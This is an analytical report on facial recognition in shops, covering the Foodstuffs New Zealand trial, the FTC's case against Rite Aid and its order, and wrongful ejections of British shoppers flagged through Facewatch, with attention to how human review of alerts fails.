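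The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's statement described the threshold as the "likelihood of the images matching". This misreads a similarity score, and a guard might make the same mistake. If a score of 90% meant a 90% chance of a match, at most about one alert in ten should have been wrong, and staff would have had little reason to leave 534 alerts unconfirmed. The Commissioner also raised the possibility of a 94% threshold for permanent use, but Foodstuffs settled on 93%.

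### How much harm the cameras prevented

Scarlatti estimated that the cameras reduced serious harmful behaviour, including assaults, abuse and disorderly conduct, by 16% in the trial stores, or about 100 events. It attributed around half of the reduction to staff approaching known offenders and the rest to offenders staying away.

The estimate rests on a weaker comparison than the one Scarlatti planned. The trial began with 25 stores that had cameras and a similar number that did not. According to Sagen, who cites the inquiry report, the stores without cameras lost enthusiasm and sent in less data as the trial went on. The evaluation ended up relying on how outcomes changed over time, without random assignment. Without good data from the stores that had no cameras, the arrest of a few prolific offenders or a change in how diligently staff wrote up incidents could look like an effect of the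 cameras.

The estimate before the final analysis was 130 events, which Consumer NZ doubted at the time. Physical violence appears to have fallen more sharply, from 12 of 85 incidents in the first half of the trial to one of 48 in the second. The Commissioner accepted that the cameras had made a clear difference, especially to the most violent incidents, but his office advised "a degree of caution" about the results. The numbers are small, and heavy news coverage of the trial may have kept some people away, an effect that could fade.

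If the cameras did prevent 100 events, staff prevented about 50 of them by making roughly 870 approaches. That is one event prevented for every 17 people approached, and one innocent person approached for every five or six events prevented. Adam Barker, Scarlatti's director, judged the risks worth it, citing a national survey of more than 1,000 adults in which 79% accepted facial recognition in shops even if it reduced harm by less than 1%. Solomon countered that nine compromised shoppers for 100 prevented events is a high rate of harm. The inquiry report gives her some support, since a majority of people in the company's own in-store survey preferred more security staff in principle.

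The trial may be the strongest evidence so far in favor of facial recognition in shops, but it is weaker evidence for the human check. Scarlatti measured the effect of the whole system and did not compare stores where two people checked each alert with stores where one person did, so the trial can't show how much the second checker added.

### Compliance and its critics

In June 2025 the Commissioner found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. He concluded that scanning every customer's face was highly intrusive, but that the safeguards reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. The finding covers only this trial, including the changes Foodstuffs made during it, and does not approve facial recognition at other retailers.

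Sagen reads the same report as proof that the trial was unlawful. The Act requires organisations to take reasonable steps to ensure personal information is accurate before they use it, and she argues that poor photographs and 117 potential failures show that Foodstuffs did not. She also argues that the trial couldn't show the cameras were necessary after the comparison with other stores failed. She questions the regulator's independence because its office had proposed the trial and Foodstuffs supervised the office's interviews with store staff.

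Her argument about accuracy goes too far. The law requires reasonable steps, and a trained pair of checkers, with the threshold raised after things went wrong, could meet that standard even though some mistakes got through. Her argument about necessity is stronger. The law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025) also notes that effectiveness alone does not justify using the technology. The trial didn't test what an extra guard at the door would have achieved, which would help show whether the cameras were needed.

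The records are the weakest part of the Commissioner's case. In his statement, he listed verification by two trained staff among the main safeguards, but in his report he counted up to 13 approaches where that check failed and 31 more where staff had not recorded a match. Together, these could make up one approach in twenty. He recommended better record-keeping, but had to judge the safeguard on the existing notes.

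Foodstuffs also didn't record the ethnicity of the people it misidentified, so the trial can't show whether mistakes fell more often on Māori and Pacific customers. The software was trained on data from similar groups in Australia, though, which Simpson Grierson says reduced the risk of bias. The Commissioner told the company to monitor how skin tone affects accuracy and how stores respond. Possible bias is a more pressing concern for a supermarket than for most shops, because 95% of New Zealanders use one of the two big grocery groups in any given week, and a person turned away by one of them may have few other places to buy food.

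### After the trial

Foodstuffs North Island kept the cameras running in the same 25 stores. Its sister company, Foodstuffs South Island, began a trial in three Christchurch supermarkets in late October 2025, with a centrally managed watchlist, according to Biometric Update. The watchlist includes only people who have been violent, threatening or aggressive in the company's stores. By early 2026 the two companies had made the system permanent in a combined 28 stores, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Facial recognition tech trialled at Briscoes, Rebel Sport*.

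Other chains have followed. Bunnings planned a trial in two Hamilton stores from April 2026, with a 93% threshold and two of its own staff checking alerts. Woolworths, the other big grocery group, told RNZ on 4 December 2026 that it was testing the technology in two Auckland stores (News Wire, *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets*, 2026). The homeware and sports retailer Briscoes started a trial in 18 stores in September 2025, and its managers call the police instead of approaching the person. This is safer for staff, but a wrongly matched customer may first hear of the mistake from a police officer.

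All of these companies must now follow the Biometric Processing Privacy Code, which covers the use of faces and other bodily data and which the Commissioner's office was writing during the inquiry. Rule 3 of the final code requires a company to tell people that it is collecting their biometric data, why, and how long it will keep it. It must also tell them how to complain and how to see and correct the data it holds about them. In the Foodstuffs trial, only 67% of surveyed customers knew about the cameras. Rule 1 requires a company to believe, on reasonable grounds, that its use of biometric data is proportionate, so it must weigh the intrusion on privacy against the problem it wants to solve.

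## The United States case against Rite Aid

Rite Aid, once one of the biggest pharmacy chains in the United States, used live facial recognition for about eight years without telling customers, and ordered employees not to disclose it. Foodstuffs, by contrast, ran its trial knowing that the Privacy Commissioner's staff would visit. Rite Aid dropped the system in July 2020 after a Reuters investigation, according to Fortune (2023). In December 2023 the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, took the company to court.

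The FTC had evidence that outside researchers rarely get, including Rite Aid's alert data, the outcomes staff recorded, internal presentations and customers' complaints. But the claims in the FTC's complaint (2023) are allegations. Rite Aid settled without a trial, neither admitting nor denying them, and said publicly that it "fundamentally" disagreed with those about facial recognition. The complaint's figures deserve more weight than its examples, because most of the figures come from the company's own systems, while the FTC chose the examples to make its case.

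### An override in the instructions

Rite Aid used the system in hundreds of stores. When the software matched a customer to someone on the watchlist, employees got an alert on a company phone. The alert generally showed the customer's picture, the watchlist picture, and an instruction that depended on why the person was listed. Staff might have to watch the person, escort a pharmacy patient to the counter, or call the police. Most listings carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant going up to the person, asking them to leave, and calling the police if they refused.

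Employees were supposed to follow the instruction only if they believed the match was correct. An employee who saw that Helen looked nothing like the listed woman could in principle leave her alone. Alerts from Rite Aid's second supplier also warned that the match was only "PROBABLE" and advised discretion.

The alerts usually left out the confidence score, Rite Aid's name for the similarity score. Alvaro Bedoya, then one of the FTC's three commissioners, counted this among the company's failures in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2023). He thought the scores would have helped staff spot false matches. The face-matching experiments give little reason to expect that, since showing people a percentage barely improved their accuracy. The scores would have been more useful at head office. According to the FTC, alerts with low scores were more likely to be false, and Rite Aid set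 the match threshold in consultation with its suppliers. The company could have raised the threshold, as Foodstuffs did, so that staff didn't receive the weakest matches.

Low-scoring matches were significantly more common in shops in areas where the largest ethnic group was Black or Asian, and for listings with typically female names. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with facial recognition were in other areas. A shop in one of those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have facial recognition. Even employees who treated every alert alike would have stopped more innocent people there.

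Nobody had established how often the software was wrong, which left the employee with the phone as the only check on its accuracy. The first supplier disclaimed responsibility for misidentification in its contract, and the FTC says Rite Aid neither asked for test results nor measured false matches during its pilot. When Rite Aid changed suppliers, it again sought no evidence of accuracy. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

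### What staff had to go on

Company policy called for one to two hours of training, but in nearly all cases Rite Aid had no record that employees had received it. The materials mostly explained how to use the websites and apps and how to add people to the watchlist. They mentioned false matches briefly or not at all. The company never taught employees how to compare two faces or judge whether a picture was good enough to compare. Some employees used the system without authorisation or training. There is little evidence that training helps people reject a computer's false match, so a better course might not have prevented many mistakes. But staff who had never heard that the system could be wrong had little reason to check its matches closely.

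Poor images made the job harder. Rite Aid told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the watchlist grew to at least tens of thousands of people, whose images the company generally kept indefinitely. Employees took the images from security footage, their own phones and sometimes photographs of driving licences. Rite Aid had sensible rules about image quality, such as requiring even lighting and both ears to be visible. But one employee told a supplier that most images from the facial recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras worked worst.

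Before asking someone to leave, staff were supposed to call out the name on the listing, a check that did not depend on faces. This is a weak test, since a real shoplifter can deny the name, but it would at least have given Helen a chance to say who she was. By July 2020, most listings had no first or last name. Employees still recorded thousands of occasions when they asked customers to leave because of a match to a nameless listing. Rite Aid didn't require them to check identification either.

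### Two thirds of alerts with no outcome

Rite Aid's first system had no way to record what happened after an alert. The second let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match" or note that they had asked the person to leave. Company policy required employees to record an outcome for every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they left the outcome blank for about two thirds of alerts. A blank might mean that nobody looked at the phone, that someone looked and did nothing, or that someone threw a customer out and didn't record it.

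Employees more likely left the button unpressed because nobody asked them why than because they received too many alerts. The FTC's figures imply that the system sent more than 20,000 alerts between mid-May and July 2020, or perhaps one to three a day in each shop. An employee could have found time to press a button that often.

Some listings told Rite Aid employees only to "observe" the person or provide customer service. On those alerts, employees recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing them. They were using their own judgement, as human oversight is supposed to allow, but they treated customers more harshly than the company had asked. Laws on oversight tend to assume that overrides will restrain a system. The FTC says the company did nothing to improve training or supervision in response to the recorded outcomes.

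The records may overstate how often staff ordered customers out instead of just watching them, because staff may have been more likely to record a removal than a few minutes of observation. Even so, the records show that employees often went beyond their instructions and that the company could have known.

### One photograph from the Bronx

On 16 May 2020, employees at a Rite Aid in the Bronx, New York, added a photograph to the watchlist. By July the software had sent more than 1,000 alerts for it, nearly 5% of all the chain's alerts in that period. More than 99% of the alerts for the photograph came from shops in or near Los Angeles. At least four times, the software reported the person in both New York and California within 24 hours.

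Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, which is about 30 if the total was close to 1,000. All of those outcomes were "Bad Match", meaning that an employee had looked at the two pictures and decided that they showed different people. As far as anyone can tell, the employees were right each time. Yet the listing stayed active, and the software kept matching it to other customers.

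Each rejection may have protected one customer, but protecting later customers required someone to collect the rejections and remove the photograph, and Rite Aid had not assigned anyone to do this. Employees almost completely ignored the rule to record rejections. Even so, if they recorded them at a steady rate, the second "Bad Match" would have arrived within about a week, and removing the photograph then would have prevented roughly nine tenths of the alerts.

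Rite Aid could also have sent each listing only to nearby shops. If the Bronx photograph had gone only to shops around New York, it would have set off about ten alerts instead of a thousand. A limit of a hundred miles could miss thieves who work in several cities, but it would still cover a thief who works several shops in one city. Between December 2019 and July 2020, more than 5,000 Rite Aid alerts came from shops over a hundred miles from the one that had made the listing. Employees complained about how many of these alerts were false.

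The phone showed an employee in Los Angeles one customer and one photograph, so the employee alone could not have discovered that the listed person seemed to be on both coasts in the same day. That was visible only in data from the whole chain. The FTC found more than 2,000 alerts that were impossible or implausible in this way. In one five-day period, a single listing set off over 900 alerts in more than 130 shops, and in several cases staff asked customers to leave because of it.

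For two other listings, employees disagreed about whether customers matched the photograph. One listing came from a shop near Seattle and produced hundreds of alerts, more than half of them in or near New York City. Staff marked over three quarters of the alerts with a recorded outcome as bad matches, but other employees, mostly in New York, followed the instruction to watch customers more closely. The other listing came from Norfolk, Virginia. Employees reported more than 100 bad matches to it, but colleagues elsewhere, who never learned of these reports, went beyond the alert's instructions and barred people from shops.

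### "A white lady with blonde hair"

The FTC's clearest evidence that staff accepted some alerts without properly checking them is an incident that Rite Aid investigated internally. The software matched a Black woman to a watchlist image that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the alert was false.

Rejecting this false match, unlike most, required no skill at comparing faces. Police operators in the London trials rejected alerts that paired people of different ethnicities, so a person who looks at both pictures can catch such a mistake. Either nobody at Rite Aid compared the pictures before acting, or somebody did and trusted the phone anyway. Bedoya attributes people's responses to face surveillance partly to automation bias, which is a plausible explanation here.

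The incident may have another explanation. Some Rite Aid alerts came with instructions to call 911 and report that a potentially violent person had entered the shop. If this alert was one of them, a frightened employee may have called first and compared the pictures afterwards, much as the principal in Baltimore County contacted the police without seeing that colleagues had cancelled the alert. The complaint doesn't include the instruction for this alert.

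In another case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The girl's mother told the company she had missed work because her daughter was so distraught. Other customers left without prescribed medicine, a more serious loss than Helen's milk.

### How often staff removed the wrong person

The complaint doesn't show how often the human check failed, which matters most for judging it. The FTC says that employees acted on false matches in "numerous instances", but gives neither the number of people they wrongly removed nor the total number of removals.

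The available figures don't show how often the alerts were wrong. If the software had sent alerts at its mid-2020 rate since December 2019, it would have sent at least about 60,000 by the end of July, and staff would have recorded outcomes for about 20,000. The FTC says staff marked "thousands" as false, which could mean anything from 2,000, a tenth of the recorded outcomes, to 9,000, nearly half. The error rate among the other 40,000 alerts could have been higher or lower. The employees who judged the matches had no training in comparing faces, so they may have marked some correct matches as bad and ejected some innocent customers.

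The complaint also lacks a comparison with Rite Aid shops that had no cameras, where guards also stopped innocent people. It asserts that the benefits did not outweigh the harm, but gives no estimate of how much theft the system prevented. Nearly all the statistics come from the last eight months of an eight-year programme. That period included the first months of the pandemic, when many customers wore masks, so the software may have made more mistakes than usual.

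If the FTC's account is accurate, the complaint shows that a company can let staff reject alerts for years without learning anything from their rejections. It is weak evidence of how common this is. Rite Aid was probably an unusually careless operator, and current software makes far fewer errors, but greater accuracy does not ensure that anyone reads the "Bad Match" reports.

### The order and who it still binds

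The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops, pharmacies and online stores for five years. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms derived from them. The order awards no money to customers. A federal court entered it in February 2024. The FTC's decision *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* put it into effect on 5 March 2024, so the ban should run until March 2029. Most of the other terms last for 20 years.

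The longer-lasting terms set conditions for any biometric security system that Rite Aid might use, including facial recognition once the ban ends. Several of them answer particular failures in the complaint:

| What the FTC alleged | What the order requires |
|---|---|
| Training that ignored false matches | Yearly training on judging alerts, image quality and automation bias |
| Two thirds of alerts without an outcome | A record, for every alert, of whether the company judged it wrong and what staff did |
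| Listings that stayed active after many bad matches | A review at least monthly to remove images linked to two or more wrong alerts |
| No testing for accuracy | Testing before use and every year, in realistic conditions, with results broken down by race, sex, age and disability |
| Customers who never learned why staff stopped them | Written notice, and a written answer to any complaint |

Rite Aid would also need a reasonable basis for listing anyone, and would have to tell the people it listed unless safety concerns prevented this. Being told would give a wrongly listed person a chance to object before a guard stopped them. The company would have to switch the system off if it lacked reliable scientific evidence that its alerts were likely to be accurate, or if it couldn't promptly remove a risk of serious harm.

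The order requires more of the company using the system than the EU's AI Act does, because the company must teach its staff about automation bias and record what they do. Such records, with both the company's verdict on each alert and the staff's response, would have made it possible to estimate the rate of wrongful removals. But the order doesn't require a second checker, or an identity check before staff ask someone to leave. Its monthly review is also slow to catch a bad photograph, since the Bronx listing could have set off about 400 alerts before the first review.

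Bedoya called the order a baseline for other companies and said future offenders should expect to accept an independent assessor. He also warned against reading it as approval of biometric surveillance in shops. The order is a settlement, so it binds only Rite Aid and its successors, but other retailers can treat it as a guide to what the FTC considered reasonable.

Rite Aid, the order's main target, went bankrupt for the second time in May 2025 and closed its last 89 stores that autumn (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). In December 2025 it sought court approval to sell its trademarks and customer loyalty data for $7.8 million to a buyer called Rite Aid LLC (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Rite Aid Seeks Nod on $7.8 Million Intellectual Property Sale*). The order covers "successors and assigns", but a court would have to decide whether that includes a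 company that buys the name and then opens stores.

The FTC's priorities have also changed. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools, saying the order burdened innovation. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that the government's AI Action Plan directed the agency to review all its existing orders, and that this was the first it set aside on those grounds. The agency objected to punishing a product merely because someone might misuse it. That argument applies poorly to Rite Aid, because the complaint describes customers whom staff had already searched and thrown out. There is no sign that the FTC has reopened the Rite Aid order, and its case page still describes the ban as in force.

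## Reports of people wrongly told to leave

The FTC had access to Rite Aid's records. Nobody has published anything similar for a British retailer, so outsiders know about mistakes in British shops mainly from customers' complaints to reporters or campaigners and the companies' replies. Almost all of these cases involve Facewatch, and the companies typically say that the software was right and somebody in the shop made a mistake.

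| Person | Place and date | Likely error | What supports this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren Rajah | Sainsbury's, Elephant and Castle, early 2026 | Wrong-person approach | Both companies say so |
| Matt Arnold | Sainsbury's, East Dulwich, August 2026 | Wrong-person approach | Both companies say so |
| Monia Indge | Sainsbury's, Bromley, November 2026 | Wrong-person approach | Facewatch says it flagged a real offender, but press accounts conflict |
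| Byron Long | B&M, Cardiff, April 2025 | Wrongful listing | Shop footage, and both companies accept it |
| Woman of 64 | Home Bargains, reported June 2025 | Wrongful listing | Her legal complaint |
| Ian Clayton | Home Bargains, Chester, February 2026 | Wrongful listing | He denies any part in the theft |
| Jennie Sanders | B&M, Birmingham, 2025 | Wrongful listing | She denies the theft |
| Woman who spoke to BBC Newsnight | Home Bargains | False match | Facewatch reportedly admitted mistaken identity |
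| Jason Killinger | Casino in Reno, Nevada, 2023 | False match | Fingerprints |

### The right alert and the wrong customer

Warren Rajah was shopping at his local Sainsbury's when a security guard and two managers surrounded him. According to Paul, in *Sainsbury’s apologises after kicking innocent man out of supermarket*, they told him that the facial recognition system had flagged him, but didn't say what he was supposed to have done. Sainsbury's and the facial recognition company later said that the system had flagged another shopper and staff had approached the wrong man.

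Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, had scanned his shopping and loyalty card at a self-checkout and was waiting for somebody to approve the alcohol when two managers refused to serve him because of an incident "earlier in the week". Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged* reports that Facewatch said it had sent a correct alert, which the retailer then mishandled. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure* reports that a friend of Arnold's returned about five minutes later and paid for the same trolley.

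Arnold said that shoplifters don't scan a trolley of shopping and their loyalty card. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a listed thief may well pay on other visits, but it was a good reason for the managers to look at the phone again.

As he left, Arnold saw his own face ringed in red on an overhead monitor, although the companies say the cameras had flagged somebody else. Some shop monitors frame every face they detect, so the ring may not mean that the system flagged him. If it does, his case was a false match. The alert itself would show who was flagged, but only the companies have it.

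Rajah's case has slightly better support. When he formally requested his data, Facewatch replied that it had no incidents or alerts associated with him, and a false reply to such a request would be more serious than a misleading press statement. But Facewatch normally deletes alerts after seven days, so a late search would find nothing even if there had been an alert.

In the newest case, on 7 November 2026, Monia Indge, a former teacher with terminal lung cancer, was shopping with her husband in Bromley when a manager told her to leave and security staff escorted her out. HeadTopics' *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Error Bans Terminal Cancer Patient for Life* states that the technology wrongly matched her with a shoplifter who had come in at the same time, but it also reports Facewatch's statement that the system had correctly flagged a known shoplifter. These accounts contradict each other.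 If Facewatch is right, this was another case of staff approaching the wrong person. The reported lifetime ban is also puzzling, since Facewatch removes entries one or two years after a person's last recorded incident, so any longer ban would have to come from Sainsbury's.

Sainsbury's responded to Rajah's and Arnold's complaints by saying that a trained manager reviews every match. Based on the companies' account, the manager was probably right to confirm the match both times. As with Helen at the tills, the mistake came afterwards, and staff could have caught it only by comparing the image on the phone with the customer.

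Facewatch's privacy notice is written as if whoever receives an alert can see the person it concerns. A guard at the door can, but a manager on the shop floor may not be able to, because Sainsbury's has confirmed that an alert can stay on a staff device for up to an hour. If the invented shop's 10,000 daily visitors arrive evenly over 15 hours, about two people walk in during the ten seconds an alert may take to arrive, and about 670 walk in over an hour. A manager who opens the alert late could be searching for a man who has already left, and may mistake someone who looks like him for the listed shopper.

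Nobody has said publicly how old the alerts were when staff approached Rajah and Arnold. A few seconds can be enough for a mix-up, as when staff stopped a woman because of the people walking in behind her.

After all three Sainsbury's cases, the companies promised or offered more training. Making alerts expire after five minutes would deal with the cause more directly, but staff who were busy during that time would miss some real offenders, which is presumably why alerts last longer.

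### On the list by mistake

On 29 April 2025 a member of staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long, in front of other customers, that he was a thief and had to leave. Staff believed he had stolen goods worth £75 on 9 April. Shipton (2026), in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*, reports that Long eventually obtained the shop's footage from 9 April, which showed him paying £7 for cat treats.

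The alert on 29 April correctly identified the man, so staff could not have caught the mistake by comparing faces. B&M had footage that would have revealed the mistake, but the alert included no instruction to watch the footage.

Facewatch reviews every incident that a shop reports, so it had a chance to stop the listing. Its reviewer either never saw Long paying at the till or saw it and accepted the report anyway. The first seems much more likely, and it would mean that the review checks whether a report is complete more than whether it is true.

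The other watchlist cases are less well documented. Home Bargains accused a 64-year-old woman of stealing paracetamol worth less than £1, according to Big Brother Watch's *My mum is “scared to go shopping alone* (2025). The campaign group supported her legal complaint about being on the watchlist. In June 2025 Facewatch confirmed that human error at a Home Bargains in Greater Manchester had put another innocent woman on the list, according to Asian Trader's *Debate heats up over facial tech as innocent shopper left humiliated*.

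Ian Clayton, 67, said he felt "helpless" when staff asked him to leave the Home Bargains in Chester (Donaldson, 2026, *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him*). He and Jennie Sanders deny the thefts that shops linked them to. Their denials alone prove little, but Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, apologised for the cases in the Guardian's investigation of wrongly accused shoppers and blamed them on human error in the shops.

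Customers who are wrongly told to leave usually can't tell what kind of error was made. In October 2026 a woman said staff at a Budgens had told her to leave for stealing "loads of meat" the week before, though she and her husband hadn't been to that shop for months. A shop could have listed the wrong face, the software could have mistaken her for somebody else, or staff could have picked the wrong customer, and all three would have looked the same to her. The same goes for Lavinia McIntyre, a former police officer whom staff told to leave a Budgens, according to *Ex-police officer wrongly flagged as a shoplifter in shop using facial recognition*, Big Brother Watch's summary of a Financial Times report.

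### Valid papers in a Reno casino

False matches are the rarest error in these reports, and the only one that comparing two pictures can catch. The most likely British example is a woman at a Home Bargains, where staff searched her bag and then threw her out. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition misidentifies woman as a shoplifter* says that Facewatch reportedly admitted mistaken identity, which could mean either a false match or staff approaching the wrong person.

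In September 2023, software at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger reportedly showed a police officer a valid driving licence and other papers in his own name. The officer suspected the papers were fake and arrested him, and Killinger spent hours in custody before fingerprints proved his identity. He reportedly settled with the casino and sued the officer in federal court over the arrest.

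The checks by the casino's security staff and then by the officer both failed. The officer's failure is more interesting because the officer had evidence that most shop guards never get. Once the officer believed the match, a good licence in another name had to be a good forgery, so it became a further reason for suspicion. Te Ani Solomon's three forms of identification did not help her in Rotorua either. An identity check protects people only if staff have decided beforehand what would persuade them that the alert is wrong.

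A fingerprint check did that for Killinger, but only after his arrest.

### What 99.98% measures

Sainsbury's answers complaints by saying that Facewatch is 99.98% accurate, but it has never been obvious what the number is a percentage of. According to IBTimes UK's *Supermarket Chain Suspends Live Facial Recognition Scanners*, Facewatch says the figure comes from testing in live retail conditions. The company also says the other 0.02% is not a real rate of misidentification but a tolerance band, which further checks filter out before alerts reach staff.

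This is difficult to follow. The figure already covers two algorithms and a human reviewer, so it is unclear which checks remain before the alert reaches the shop. If those checks remove every error, 100% of alerts should be correct.

The 99.98% figure most naturally means the share of alerts that name the right person. On that reading, about ten of the 50,288 alerts Facewatch sent in a single month were wrong. Retail Systems' *Retailers’ AI facial recognition technology ‘falsely accusing’ shoppers of theft* gives a similar monthly total for March 2026. Asian Trader (2026) puts the total for January to June at 297,433, which would include about 59 wrong alerts. By November Facewatch was sending roughly 80,000 alerts a month, of which about 16 would be wrong.

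That would be an excellent record, far better than the invented shop's, where more than half of all alerts are wrong. Staff would still need to catch the false matches. If they accepted them as often as Edakoth's volunteers did at the strictest threshold, they would accept about two of the ten in that month, or roughly 25 people a year. However, the companies don't attribute any of the Sainsbury's cases to a false match.

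A second reading is that the system is right about 99.98% of the people it scans. Arnold seems to have had this in mind when he said that even a small error rate affects a lot of people, given the millions who shop at Sainsbury's each week. (He quoted an error rate of 0.2%, ten times the correct 0.02%.) But if the errors were false alerts, there would be too many of them. Two thousand shops with a thousand visitors each per day would generate 400 false alerts a day, about a quarter of the daily average for all Facewatch alerts in the first half of 2026. A company with that many false alerts would be unlikely to advertise the figure.

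Facewatch has also published figures of 99.87% "in live conditions" for its algorithm and 99.97% for people and software together. If these were shares of alerts, they would mean about 65 and 15 wrong alerts in the same month. The improvement may be real, but the figures measure slightly different things, and they are hard to compare without stated denominators.

Presumably one of Facewatch's analysts decides whether an alert was correct by comparing the two pictures, since the company has no way to ask shoppers for identification. An alert for a lookalike who fools the analyst would then count as correct. The police in the London tests learned that most of their stops were mistakes only because they checked people's identities.

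If the table describes the errors correctly, seven of its eight British customers could have had the same experience even with software that never made a mistake. Facewatch would count the alert for Byron Long as correct because he was the man in the stored picture. It would also count the alerts that led staff to Rajah and Arnold as correct.

### Human error

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the person nearest to an automated system with the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an accident happens, that worker takes the blame despite having had only limited control, which protects the system and its makers. Her main examples were the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators than on the machines and organisations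 around them.

The idea only partly fits the Facewatch cases. The staff who stopped Rajah had plenty of control. They could have compared his face with the picture, and apparently nobody did so carefully, so "human error" is a fair description. However, shop staff didn't decide how long an alert stays on a phone, and a complaint about one manager's mistake gives nobody a reason to ask how that was decided.

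It fits Long's case better. In reply to his complaint, Facewatch said that authorised users must confirm the accuracy of what they submit, and that it had immediately suspended the user responsible. The reply, as Shipton quotes it, did not mention Facewatch's own review, which had let the report through.

"Human error" is also the legally safer explanation for a shop, because it implies that a manager made the decision, and British law restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

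The fullest defence of the companies' view is *Is tech blaming making facial recognition a victim of its own success?* by Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner who is now a non-executive director of Facewatch. Sampson argues that live facial recognition registers a possible match, without accusing anyone, and leaves the decision to a person. Keeping a person in the process, he says, means keeping some human fallibility. He compares the technology to a roadside breath test, which gives the officer grounds to ask for a proper sample. He also warns that blaming the technology lets organisations escape responsibility for how they use it.

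That last warning is a good one, and it doesn't contradict Elish. It is meant to stop organisations from blaming their software, while Elish wants to stop them from blaming their most junior employee. The one-hour limit, the training and the number of staff on duty were also human decisions, made by somebody at Facewatch or Sainsbury's.

The breath test comparison weakens his argument, though. A driver who fails a roadside test gives an evidential sample before any court convicts them. No stronger test followed Rajah's ejection, and he had to prove his innocence to a company he had never heard of.

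The companies' stronger argument is that reported errors are rare. Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* reports that Fisher compared the Guardian's cases, which he counted as three errors, with more than 500,000 alerts a year. Facewatch told TechRadar that it operates in thousands of shops every day, and that presenting exceptional incidents as typical creates unnecessary fear. Shop workers also face danger. British Retail Consortium figures show about 1,600 incidents of violence and abuse against them a day, up from 455 in 2019–20.

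Sainsbury's says that logged theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% in its first two trial shops, and that 92% of the offenders identified there did not come back. After Indge's case it gave a lower figure, eight in ten. This is thin evidence because it comes from two shops with no published comparison. Counting people who stay away can also mislead, because some may have been wrongly identified. Long hasn't been back to the Cardiff B&M since April 2025, so such a count there would have included him as a deterred thief until somebody corrected his record.

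### Who answers a complaint

Sainsbury's staff sent Rajah to Facewatch, which asked him for a photograph and a copy of his passport. Facewatch told Asian Trader that it treats a question about whether someone is on its database as a formal request for personal data, that the law obliges it to verify who is asking, and that it deletes the documents afterwards. This defence is reasonable but limited. Facewatch can't look for a face without a picture of it, and telling strangers who is on a list of suspected thieves would be much worse than asking for identification.

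When staff approach the wrong person, Facewatch can't explain why. It held nothing about Rajah, so it could tell him only that he wasn't on its list. Only Sainsbury's could say why its managers had approached him. Long, by contrast, needed Facewatch to delete its entry about him and needed B&M's footage to show why it should. A customer who doesn't know which error occurred won't know which company to write to, and has to disclose more personal data to find out.

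Indge scanned a QR code outside the shop, which took her to Facewatch's website. She says she then got automated replies and reference numbers, and received an apology only after writing to the chief executive of Sainsbury's, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Γυναίκα με καρκίνο τελικού σταδίου αποκλείστηκε ισόβια από σούπερ μάρκετ*. Sainsbury's apologised at the same time to another customer, a Mr Sinkevych, for his experience in one of its shops. Facewatch keeps detected faces and alerts for up to seven days, though it can hold data longer if it expects legal proceedings, so a customer who delays asking for the images may lose them as evidence.

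When TechRadar asked who is liable for an error, Facewatch said that it is responsible for its technology and processes, that retailers are responsible for how their staff treat customers, and that legal liability depends on the facts. This division, though sensible on paper, does not cover what happens between the two companies, where an alert for one man led to an accusation against another.

The compensation offered has been small. B&M offered Long a £25 voucher, which he called an insult. Sainsbury's offered Arnold and Indge £150 each. Arnold gave his vouchers to a food bank, and Indge refused the offer.

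The data regulator, the ICO, handles complaints that customers can't resolve with the retailer. It can investigate and order changes, but it can't award compensation, so a customer who wants more than a voucher has to go to court. After Big Brother Watch referred an earlier incident to it, the ICO investigated Facewatch and closed the case in 2023 without requiring further action. In February 2026 it confirmed it was seeking information from B&M and Facewatch about Long. It has called the accounts of wrongly accused shoppers "harrowing" and promised more guidance for retailers.

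The ICO is well placed to deal with Long's case, since accuracy is a basic duty under data protection law. Rajah's case is harder for it to deal with because his complaint is mainly about a manager who approached the wrong man, and the watchlist entry that led to this may have been accurate.

Facewatch suspended its alerts at the East Dulwich shop at Sainsbury's request while the retailer reviewed what had happened. TechRadar's *Sainsbury’s 'dangerous' facial recognition is back, months after ejecting an innocent shopper* reported that the alerts were running there again by October.

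### How many cases nobody reports

Three errors in 500,000 alerts would be about one in 167,000. The three are the people one newspaper found, so the figure is a minimum. Most people who leave a shop in embarrassment don't contact a journalist, and some of those whom guards only follow round the aisles never learn why.

In the New Zealand trial, where an evaluator and a regulator were both looking for mistakes, staff wrongly approached nine people after 1,742 alerts. At that rate, 500,000 alerts a year would lead to about 2,600 wrong approaches. The British figure is probably lower because Facewatch checks matches again before sending them, although that can prevent only false matches. The true number could be almost anywhere between three and a few thousand, a range too wide to support either the companies' reassurance or the campaigners' alarm.

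The reports are also a poor guide to which error is most common. Reporters and campaigners pick cases they can confirm and that readers will care about, and the companies supply most of the facts about what went wrong. The cases are hard to count, too. TechRadar changed some names, so one or two of its October accounts may describe people already covered elsewhere.

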